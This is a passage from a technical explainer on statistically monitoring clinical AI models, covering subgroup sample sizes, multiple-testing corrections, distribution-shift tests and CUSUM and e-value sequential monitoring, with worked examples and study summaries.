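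All three approaches need enough patients with the outcome in each group. To estimate a sensitivity p to within d on either side with 95% confidence, the number of events required is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025 = 246 events. At an event rate of 10%, the group must contain 2,460 patients. If the group makes up 10% of all patients, the hospital needs records from 24,600 patients, and if it makes up 1%, from 246,000. Accepting a margin of 10 points reduces the 24,600 to about 6,200.

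Twelve of AFISP's 13 groups had fewer than 2,460 patients, although event rates are probably higher in groups this sick. Combining attributes shrinks groups quickly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 people with diabetes that included 620 women over 80, of whom only six were Hispanic. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), only 57 of 156 groups were large enough for a reliable comparison of two models.

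A model may perform seriously worse in a small patient group even if the difference is not statistically significant. For example, with 25 events and an observed sensitivity of 80%, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%.

### False discoveries

Searching many groups can also produce false alarms. If a model works equally well in 100 groups and a hospital tests each at the 5% level, the hospital should expect five false alarms. The apparent gaps can be large. If the true sensitivity is 80% in every group and each group has 50 events, the lowest measured sensitivity among 100 independent groups would typically be about 66%.

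The most direct remedy is a confirmation set. The hospital searches one part of its records, writes down the few groups it suspects, and tests only those groups in patients it kept out of the search. A group that looked bad by luck will usually return to about 80%. But splitting the records leaves fewer events in each part, so small groups become even harder to assess. Later patients or another hospital's records can also serve as the confirmation set, but then a change in the gap may be due to a shift.

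Corrections for multiple testing use all the data at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. This is strict, and it can miss real failures. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

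p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × α

where α is the chosen rate. It then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. Suppose the four smallest p-values from ten groups are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.035, and the rest exceed 0.1. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the fourth limit is 0.04, so the procedure flags four groups. Bonferroni at 5% has a limit of 0.005 and flags one.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that the looser standard suits this task, because a false flag does less harm than a false assurance that a group is safe. A false flag leads to some unnecessary checking. The stricter standard is better for a claim that the model is safe in every group.

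### Pooling estimates

Data from related groups can also make a group's estimate more precise. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression to the results of all groups, with effects for attributes such as age and sex and for their combinations. A penalty pulls the effects towards zero unless the data clearly support them, so an estimate for older Hispanic women also draws on data from older women and Hispanic patients in general. In their tests, this method was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups.

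A simpler version moves each group's result towards the overall average. The group's own result gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true performance between groups and σ is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose τ is 5 percentage points, the average sensitivity is 80%, and the score catches only five of ten events in a small group. Using the average sensitivity to calculate it, σ is 12.6 points. The weight is then 0.14, and the estimate is 76% instead of 50%. With 125 of 250 events caught, the weight would be 0.80 and the estimate 56%.

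This protects against overreacting to results from ten patients, but it could hide a small group in which the model does fail. A hospital should therefore report the raw counts too.

Pooling data on the same patient group from several hospitals adds real events. Ten hospitals with 25 events each would together have the 246 needed, and they could share counts instead of patient records. However, the pooled sensitivity may not apply to every hospital. If true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a hospital could be 10 points below the average.

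### Why a group does worse

A confirmed gap can have several causes, and a repair for one may be useless for another. The easiest to fix is a shortage of training cases. In the AFISP study, the researchers retrained the deterioration model with more patients who had anaemia and lung disease. With 2,000 of these patients, the group's AUROC rose to about the level of many other flagged groups. Performance across all patients also improved.

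A model can fail in a patient group because a device measures that group inaccurately, and collecting more records does not correct the error. A pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tends to read too high in people with darker skin. If a patient's true oxygen saturation is 87% and the device shows 92%, a deterioration score may treat the patient as stable. The hospital needs a better device or a blood test to confirm the reading. If it also uses the oximeter to define the outcome, for example as a saturation below 90%, the same error may keep the evaluation from counting this patient as missed.

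A disease can also look different in different groups, as with the electrocardiograms of young Black athletes. The model then needs information about the group, or separate calibration for it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that adding the group should improve predictions if patients with the same inputs have different risks depending on their group. If only the mix of inputs differs between groups, adding the group does not improve a model that already predicts as well as possible from those inputs.

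A model that predicts every patient's risk exactly can still detect a larger share of events in one group than in another. Suppose half the patients in one group have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 95%, while in another group the risks are 30% and 70%. If the model flags patients whose risk is above 50%, it catches 95% of events in the first group and 70% in the second. Retraining cannot close this gap, but a new medical test that better separates high-risk from low-risk patients in the second group might.

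Biased labels are harder to detect, because the evaluation uses the same labels. In the shoulder, arm and hand X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease had originally been labeled "abnormal", compared with 92% of fractures. Training on more images with such labels would teach the model to repeat the omissions. Experts have to relabel at least a sample before anyone can measure the gap.

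A model may perform worse on a group for reasons other than the attribute that defines the group. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that distorted breast tissue on mammograms raised the risk of a missed abnormality, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association with missed cases. Comparing patients with the same findings across groups can reveal when the attribute is not the cause, before a hospital collects more data from the wrong patients. If the cause remains unknown, Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending the group's cases to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

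## Statistical tests for a change in the data

A hospital using a model needs to know whether its current patients still resemble those on whom the model was shown to work. Outcomes may take weeks to arrive, but the inputs and predictions are available immediately, so the usual first step is to compare a recent sample of these with an older one.

### The two-sample problem

The test compares a reference sample from a period when the model worked well with a recent sample, which might cover the last 30 days. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. A test statistic measures how far the samples differ, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. The hospital raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a false-alarm rate α, usually 5%.

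Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate two questions. The first is whether the data have changed, with the null hypothesis

p₀ = p₁

where p₀ and p₁ are the distributions before and after deployment. The second is whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, with the null hypothesis

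M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M is a measure such as sensitivity. If the hospital tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points, a true fall from 80% to 77% satisfies the second null hypothesis, however many patients the hospital tests. Any difference at all between the distributions violates the first. The performance test needs outcome labels, so Dolin and colleagues run it after a test on the data has raised an alarm.

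### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one variable at a time. F₀(x) is the share of reference patients with a value of x or less, and F₁(x) is the same share among recent patients. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

With large samples of n₀ and n₁ patients, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.36 × √[(n₀ + n₁)/(n₀n₁)].

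Suppose four reference patients have lactates of 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 mmol/L, and four recent patients have 1.8, 2.4, 3.1 and 4.0. At 1.5 mmol/L, F₀ is 0.75 and F₁ is 0. No other value gives a larger gap, so D is 0.75.

Samples this small need a permutation test instead of the formula. If nothing has changed, chance alone determines which readings are "reference" and which are "recent". There are 70 ways to divide the eight readings into two groups of four, and 16 of them give a D of at least 0.75. The p-value is therefore 16/70, or 23%, so the test raises no alarm even though the median lactate has doubled. With larger samples, a computer shuffles the labels about 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one.

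Shuffling assumes that the records are interchangeable. If some patients contribute ten X-rays each, the hospital should shuffle patients, not images, or it will get too many false alarms.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many variables together. It uses a kernel k, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical patients and close to 0 for very different ones:

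MMD² = average k between reference patients + average k between recent patients − 2 × average k between a reference and a recent patient

If the distributions are the same, patients from different periods are as similar as patients from the same period, and the result is close to zero. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use the kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two patients' data and σ is the median distance in the combined sample.

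The median distance between the eight lactate readings is 1.0. The average similarity is 0.69 among the reference readings, 0.34 among the recent ones and 0.32 between the groups, so MMD² is 0.69 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.39. Only 4 of the 70 ways to split the readings into two groups of four give a value this high, so the p-value is 5.7%. MMD comes closer to an alarm than the KS test because it uses the distances between readings, while the KS test uses only their order. With so few patients, even a complete separation would give a p-value of 2/70, or 2.9%.

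### A classifier that separates old data from new

Another method is to train a classifier to guess which period a record comes from. The hospital takes equal numbers of reference and recent records, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier will be right 50% of the time on average, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. With 100 test records, 61 correct answers are enough for an alarm at the 5% level, and with 10,000 records, about 5,100 are enough.

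The records that the classifier most confidently assigns to the recent period can help staff find the cause of a change, for example if most come from one scanner. But the hospital has to remove dates and software version numbers first, because they would identify the period even if the patients had not changed.

### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection compares the model's outputs in the two periods, for example with a KS test on the predicted risks. It doesn't require outcomes or access to the model's internals. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that classifies 0.1% of chest X-rays as pneumonia for months and then 5% in one week of January.

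They prove that under a pure prevalence shift, the distribution of predicted classes changes if and only if the frequency of the outcomes does. For the deterioration score, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, an event rate of π gives

share of patients with an alert = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π

If the event rate π rises from 10% to 20%, the share of patients with an alert rises from 17% to 24%. The hospital can use the 24% to estimate the new event rate as (0.24 − 0.1)/0.7 = 20%. The proof excludes models that raise alerts equally often for sick and healthy patients, because their alert rate does not depend on π.

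The estimate is wrong if something other than the event rate has changed. A faulty analyser that raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 18% would also produce alerts for about 24% of patients, with no change in the event rate. None of the four tests can detect pure concept drift, which changes neither the model's inputs nor its outputs.

### Raw data, representations and outputs

A hospital can apply these tests to the raw data, to the model's outputs or to a representation, which is the list of numbers a neural network uses to summarise each image. Rabanser and colleagues compared these options on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, which they altered by adding noise, rotating images or removing some images of one class. The table gives the share of altered samples that each method detected.

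| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on a representation | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Classifier for old and new data | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) ranked the methods differently in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, using 130,486 photographs of the retina. They preferred the classifier. In the table below, the classifier and the kernel of the MMD test were each trained on 1,000 images from each period. The table shows results for small images because the MMD test could not process larger ones.

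| Change in the recent sample | Classifier, 50 test images | MMD, 50 test images | Classifier, 500 test images | MMD, 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 64% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Only one ethnic group | 68% | 34% | 89% | 100% |
| Only lower-quality images | 23% | 12% | 98% | 42% |
| Only women | 5% | 9% | 7% | 18% |

The classifier did better with few test images, but with 500 it was clearly better only for image quality. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from these photographs, and even at full resolution the classifier needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. All these changes are extreme, since the recent sample contained only people from the chosen group. A real hospital would usually see a smaller change and need more images to detect it.

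Testing outputs is convenient, but it can miss a change that hardly affects the current predictions. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) presents a case study in monitoring a model that predicts hospital admissions from 48 variables at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells. Monitoring of the inputs detected the change by the middle of the year. The model used each patient's latest result, so the distribution shifted gradually as patients had new tests. After 18 months, the error would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1 point for about 1%. A test on the outputs could easily have missed this, and would not have identified the kit as the cause.

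### Window, reference period and season

A longer window includes more patients but dilutes a sudden change with older data. Ten days after a hospital replaces its scanner, only a third of a 30-day sample comes from the new machine. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments with 100 images, KS tests on the outputs detected 64% of changes that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected a tenth of the images.

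Pooling data from several hospitals can make a fault at one site harder to detect, because a fault at one of ten sites affects only about a tenth of the pooled sample. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) therefore simulates a system in which each site runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on its own outputs. Each site's sample is smaller than the pooled one, so the system calculates p-values by permutation.

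The result of a drift test also depends on the reference data. If these are the developer's training data, a new hospital may get an alarm on the first day because its patients differ from the developer's. A better choice is data from a local period in which the hospital has checked the model against outcomes. Some systems use a rolling reference, such as the month before last, which adapts to lasting changes but can miss slow ones. If the average lactate rises by 0.02 mmol/L a month, neighbouring months look alike, although the rise over a year is 0.24 mmol/L.

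Seasonal changes cause predictable alarms. Flu makes January's patients differ from October's every year, so the hospital should compare January's data with data from earlier Januaries, preferably several, in case one was unusual.

### Testing many variables

Testing many variables produces false alarms, just as searching many patient groups does. For 50 variables, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level of each test from 5% to 0.1%. With 100 patients in each sample, the smallest significant D then rises from 0.19 to 0.28, and the hospital would need about twice as many patients to bring it back to 0.19. Koch and colleagues think the correction partly explains why KS tests on the outputs did worse than the classifier for most of the changes in their study.

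A joint test such as MMD avoids the correction for multiple testing, and it can also detect changes in how variables relate to each other. If potassium and creatinine stopped rising together but each kept the same distribution, separate KS tests would miss the change. However, a joint test does not identify which variable changed. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests detected changes about as well as joint ones, despite the correction.

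### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

The pandemic provided a real change on which to try these methods. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients at a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken between 2016 and 2020. Their model looked for 14 findings. They compared three detectors, all based on MMD:

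- **The image detector** used a representation of 512 numbers from a separate network.
- **The output detector** used the model's 14 predictions.
- **The combined detector** used both.

For the pandemic, they report results from the combined detector. Each test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The model's average AUROC barely changed during the first wave, but the detector found a change in the data when COVID-19 arrived and another when the wave ended, both after a delay. Some delay was inevitable because the recent period had to fill with new patients, and the researchers lengthened it when too few came. The reference period also moved forward, so the return to normal looked like a second change. The researchers did not correct the p-values for repeated testing.

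The stable AUROC is weak evidence that the model was still safe, because it was an average over 14 findings that did not include COVID-19, and because software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports.

Kore and colleagues then created artificial changes by replacing part of the recent sample with patients from one group. The combined detector was usually the most sensitive, and the output detector was nearly as good. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector detected a change when added patients aged 18–35 made up 5% of the sample, but added patients over 65 had to make up 30%.

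The difference between 5% and 30% overstates the gap in the detector's sensitivity to the two age groups. Replacing 5% of patients with young adults raised that group's share from 6% to about 11%. Replacing 30% with patients over 65 raised their share only from 62% to 73%, because many of the patients replaced were already over 65. The detector still needed a change of 11 percentage points for older patients, compared with 5 for young adults, so a hospital can't assume that a detector protects all groups equally.

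The number of images mattered even more. With samples of 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when men added by the researchers made up half of the recent sample. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once the added men made up 40%. The collection averages about 4,000 usable images a month, so a smaller hospital might wait many months for a sample of that size.

### Yearly changes in MIMIC-IV

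In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of years from 2008 to 2019, rather than just two periods. They used 239,246 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, and 2.91% of these admissions ended in death. They condensed 61 variables into three, estimated their distribution in each year, and grouped the years by similarity.

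The years fell into two groups, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, mainly because a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases replaced about 13,000 diagnosis codes with 68,000. Grouping the codes into broad chapters did not remove the difference.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each year's data to predict death, and tested each model on all 12 years. Models generally did better on years that used the same edition of the codes as their training data. The grouping of years by model performance closely matched the grouping by data, with p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 in 23 of 24 comparisons and 0.08 in the other.

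These p-values treat the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other. Any two quantities that changed once in the middle of the decade would appear related, so the study is essentially one example of a coding change that affected both the data and the models. The three condensed variables retained only 15% of the variation in the original data, although condensing the data differently gave the same two groups. Admission dates were uncertain by up to a year, but the main conclusions held when the researchers used three-year periods.

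### Checking one patient at a time

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data and flags any new patient who falls outside it. Because it checks patients one at a time, a hospital can use it without waiting for a full sample. Jones and Farrow (2025), in *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift*, trained one on 21 measurements from 569 breast tumour samples, plus 145 synthetic malignant samples to balance the classes. They set it to treat about 1% of the training data as outliers.

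The simulated drift consisted of tumours whose sizes were centred slightly below the smallest or above the largest in the data, with three levels of random variation. Of 10,000 simulated tumours at each level, the method failed to flag 27 (0.3%) at the lowest, 486 (4.9%) at the middle and 851 (8.5%) at the highest.

This was an easy test, because most of the simulated tumours lay at or beyond the edge of the training data. Jones and Farrow also tested only drifted cases, so their results do not show how often the method would flag ordinary new patients. The method can also miss a change in the patient mix. If a ward that treated adults of all ages began to admit only patients over 80, each of them might still resemble someone in the training data. The method would then flag nobody, although a two-sample test could detect the change.

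### Too little data and too much

The smallest difference a test can detect depends on the number of patients. The table shows the smallest significant D in a KS test at the 5% level, and the shift in a normally distributed variable that would produce it.

| Patients in each sample | Smallest significant D | Shift in the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.15 |
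| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.015 |

With 100 patients in each sample, the test can easily miss a dangerous change. For example, a fault in the potassium analyser might affect only dialysis patients, who make up 10% of the sample. However wrong their readings are, the fault can shift the cumulative distribution by at most 0.10, well below the limit of 0.19. Testing dialysis patients separately would avoid this dilution but leave only ten patients in each sample.

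With 100,000 patients, almost any difference is statistically significant. If lactate has a standard deviation of 1 mmol/L, an average shift of 0.015 mmol/L is enough, far less than any doctor would act on. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares average heart rates in MIMIC-IV between 2008–2010 and 2020–2022 and reports a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, although the difference in means is small. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this did not reduce the model's accuracy.

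Making α smaller reduces false alarms but doesn't solve this problem, because these differences are real. The hospital should decide in advance how large a difference in each variable would justify an investigation, collect data from enough patients to detect it, and report the size of any difference alongside the p-value. The right limit also depends on the model, since a shift of 0.2 mmol/L in potassium might change many alerts in one score and none in another that hardly uses potassium.

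## Control charts and sequential tests for continuous monitoring

The stated false-alarm rate of a two-sample test applies to a single comparison, but a hospital monitoring a model repeats the comparison every week or every day. If nothing changes and each weekly test uses new patients, weekly tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm within a year. The first false alarm comes after 20 weeks on average.

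Adding new data to the old at each look slows this inflation but does not stop it. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated trials with 20 looks at the accumulating results. The false-positive rate was 13 to 15% for methods meant to keep it at 2.5%.

Two other measures are more useful for continuous monitoring. The average time to a false alarm is how long a method runs, on average, before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is how long it takes to raise one after a real change. Improving one measure usually worsens the other. If the hospital ran its weekly test at the 0.1% level, false alarms would be about 1,000 weeks apart, but a small, lasting change could go unnoticed for months because each test uses only one week's patients.

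### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from one patient to the next, so a small change becomes visible if it lasts. The imaginary hospital has a chest X-ray tool that raises an alert for 10% of images. It wants to know quickly if the odds of an alert double, from 1:9 to 2:9, which would raise the alert rate to 18.2%.

An alert is 0.182/0.1 = 1.82 times as probable after this change as before it. The absence of an alert is 0.818/0.9 = 0.909 times as probable. For independent images these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. With an expected alert rate p and an odds multiplier R, the score for each image is

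log[R / (1 − p + Rp)] if there is an alert

log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)] if there is none

Here, each alert adds 0.598 and each image without one subtracts 0.095. If nothing has changed, the average score per image is 0.1 × 0.598 − 0.9 × 0.095 = −0.026, so the sum tends to fall. After the change, the average is 0.182 × 0.598 − 0.818 × 0.095 = 0.031, so the sum tends to rise.

A plain sum would react slowly to a late change. After 1,000 normal images it would have fallen to about −26, and it would need about 850 images after the change just to get back to zero. The CUSUM chart therefore never lets the sum W fall below zero:

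Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + scoreₜ)

The CUSUM chart raises an alarm when W exceeds a limit h. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared it with a plain running total that surgeons use to track deaths. In their simulation, 10% of patients were expected to die, and six died in a row after 93 ordinary patients. The CUSUM chart was above its limit of 3.4 at patient 100 in every run, because the six deaths added 6 × 0.598 = 3.59 to W. The running total was outside its limits in only 32% of runs.

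*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) states that if the observations are independent and the hospital knows the alert rates before and after the change, no method with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than this chart. The chart takes longer to detect a change of a different size than a chart designed for that size would. A second chart with R = 0.5 can detect a fall in alerts.

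### Risk adjustment

The alert rate can also rise because the hospital is seeing older patients. A risk-adjusted CUSUM chart allows for this by giving each patient their own expected probability of an alert, p, usually from a logistic regression on characteristics such as age and sex. Alerts count for more when they are less expected. If p is 30% for an 85-year-old, an alert adds 0.43 to the CUSUM and its absence subtracts 0.26. If p is 2% for a 25-year-old, an alert adds 0.67 and its absence subtracts only 0.02.

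Risk adjustment does not keep the false-alarm rate constant when the patient mix changes. To get about 1,300 patients between false alarms, Steiner and Woodall used a control limit of 3.4 at an expected event rate of 10%, but 2.9 was enough at 5% and 1.7 at 1%. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, tested more than 100,000 patient mixes based on heart surgery data. Some changes in the mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms. A hospital should recalculate its limit when its patient mix changes substantially.

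### Setting the limit by simulation

A simple formula guarantees an average time to a false alarm of at least eʰ cases. For a limit of 3.4 that is only 30 cases, far below the 1,300 that Steiner and Woodall report, so hospitals normally use simulation instead:

1. Take the expected probabilities of patients from a period when the model worked well.
2. Draw a random result for each patient from these probabilities, so that nothing has changed.
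3. Run the chart and record when it first exceeds a trial limit.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the results.
5. Raise or lower the limit until the average reaches the target.

With a limit of 3.4 and an average rise of 0.031 per image, the X-ray tool's chart would take roughly 100 images to detect a doubling of the odds. A hospital that relied on the formula would need a limit of 7.2 to guarantee 1,300 images between false alarms, which would about double the delay. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, making them ten times rarer adds only about log(10)/0.031 = 75 images.

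The simulation assumes that the expected rate is correct. If the hospital estimates it from 200 images, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If the true rate is 10% but the estimate is 8%, the sum drifts down by 0.008 per image instead of 0.026 when nothing has changed, and false alarms become much more frequent. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* compares ways of adjusting the limit for this error. The methods differ most when the estimated rate is low, as it would be for a rare finding.

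### Mammography models

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), a team that includes FDA researchers, tested CUSUM charts on a breast cancer model in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*. They used mammograms from the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset and simulated a sudden change. The charts tracked the share of examinations that the model classified as negative, which a hospital can calculate without knowing who has cancer.

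The chart took an average of 5 days to detect a change of 1.5 times the standard deviation of the daily figure, with 293 days between false alarms. The researchers expected that, at an average of 40 examinations a day, settings that kept the detection delay short would produce almost no false alarms in 60 days.

The size of change these results cover depends on the number of patients. If a model calls 85% of examinations negative and a hospital does 40 a day, the daily share of negatives has a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points from chance alone. A change of 1.5 standard deviations is 8.5 points at that hospital, but only 2.7 points at one that does 400 examinations a day. A small hospital would therefore need longer to detect the same loss.

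An earlier study by the same group describes its experiment in more detail (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*). It used 12,800 examinations of women without cancer, at 100 a day for 60 days before the change and 60 days after it. The change was a filter that removed noise from the images and raised the model's specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%. For a daily figure x with a normal average of μ, the two sums are

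S_high = max(0, previous S_high + x − μ − kσ)

S_low = max(0, previous S_low + μ − x − kσ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily figure. The allowance kσ stops small fluctuations from adding up. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds hσ. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times with each setting.

| Limit h | Allowance k | Average detection delay | Average time to a false alarm |
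|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 4 | 1 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 5 | 1 | 8.9 days | no false alarms |

The longest times are rough estimates, because each run had only 60 days without a change. For example, 14,979 days corresponds to four false alarms in 1,000 runs. Small changes also took much longer to detect. In a separate simulation, a fall of 0.6 standard deviations took 27 days to detect with k = 0.6 and h = 4, but 184 days with k = 1 and the same h. Both studies simulated only sudden changes, so they do not show how quickly the charts would detect a gradual one.

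### FAMOS

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) combines a CUSUM chart of a model's outputs with checks on its inputs and users. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested it at two large UK National Health Service trusts (hospital organisations). Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. "Federated" means that each trust processes its own images and shares only summary results.

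The study simulated live use with old chest X-rays, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second. Two commercial AI tools read the images, and neither supplier updated its tool during the study. Results appeared on the monitoring dashboard after an average of 20 seconds.

**Input images.** A separate network turned each X-ray into a representation, which the researchers condensed to 27 numbers. They measured how far each image was from the average. At the first site, 78 of the 898 images exceeded the distance limit, and 90% of these had real quality problems, most often poor patient positioning. This could help staff find images to retake, but it is weak evidence about drift. The researchers set the limit slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images, so the method would flag nearly a tenth of any collection, whatever its quality.

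Luis and colleagues monitored AI tools with a separate CUSUM chart for each finding that each tool could report, risk-adjusted for patients' age and sex. They designed the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. For each chart, they used 5,000 simulated runs to set a limit with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study period.

Most findings were stable. The first tool reported one type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often. The second tool reported more masses than expected in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. These four alarms may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If the two tools each reported 20 findings, separate charts for increases and decreases would make 80 charts, and four false alarms would be expected.

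**Agreement between readers and AI.** Four readers at each site, two for each tool, accepted or rejected the AI's results for 18 images in each of ten sessions over three months. To accept a result, they had to agree with every finding. At the first site, where the readers were experienced radiographers, agreement started at 72% and showed no trend. At the second, where they were senior trainee radiologists, the odds of agreement rose by about 8% per session (p = 0.02), which took modelled agreement from 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

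According to the study's abstract, this suggests "evolving automation bias", a growing tendency to trust the AI too much. The main text is more cautious, because nobody checked whether the accepted results were right. The trainees may have learned when the tool was reliable. They also fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call work, while the radiographers had dedicated sessions. Image difficulty could have varied between sessions too.

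No individual reader crossed the limits on a separate chart of agreement with the AI, though one trainee came close to the upper limit and another agreed with it less and less. The chart plotted a plain running total against curved limits, like the surgical chart that Steiner and Woodall criticise, so it could easily miss a change that began late.

The input and output results come only from the first site because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data too late. A hospital that investigates an alarm months after a change would have the same problem, so it should decide before monitoring begins how long to keep these data.

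### Tests that stay valid at every look

A CUSUM chart's limit controls only the average time until a false alarm, so the chart will eventually raise one. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the hospital checks the results.

Such a test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For the X-ray tool, the hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.82 after each alert and by 0.909 after each image without one. If the alert rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.82 + 0.9 × 0.909 = 1, so the stake is not expected to grow. The stake is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed.

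By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that such a stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The hospital can therefore check the stake after every image and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The multipliers are the CUSUM scores before taking logarithms, but unlike the CUSUM, the stake has no floor. After 1,000 normal images it has typically shrunk to e⁻²⁶. If the odds of an alert then double, the stake takes about 850 images to return to its starting value and another 100 to reach 20. The delay arises because the test's guarantee must hold however long monitoring continues.

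One remedy is to place a new bet at every image. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example in which the bet that begins at image j has a stake of 1/[j(j + 1)], so the stakes add up to 1. A bet that begins at image 1,000 has a stake of about a millionth of a unit and needs about 450 more images to reach the alarm level than a bet with a stake of one unit. A CUSUM chart in effect gives every bet a full unit, so it detects late changes faster but controls only the average time to a false alarm.

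How much statistical power an anytime-valid test loses also depends on how often staff check the results. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trials with 20 planned looks, a conventional method designed for that schedule detected a real treatment effect in 86.1% of trials, compared with 72.3% for the e-value method. With continuous monitoring, the e-value method did better. Anytime-valid tests are therefore most attractive when staff check results often or at irregular times.

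Researchers have also used e-values to monitor calibration and fairness. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a test for credit models that takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks only whether the predicted differences in risk between borrowers are still right. A clinical version could raise an alarm when the model was wrong about which patients were at higher risk, but not when deaths rose equally for all patients, as in a bad flu season.

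### Conformal martingales and WATCH

The betting test for the X-ray tool requires a known alert rate. A conformal martingale needs only a score for each patient, such as the model's prediction error. It calculates a p-value, the share of scores so far that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the patients are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bettor who expects errors to grow can multiply the stake by

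1 + ε(p − 0.5)

with ε = −1. A p-value of 0.1, which indicates an unusually large error, multiplies the stake by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

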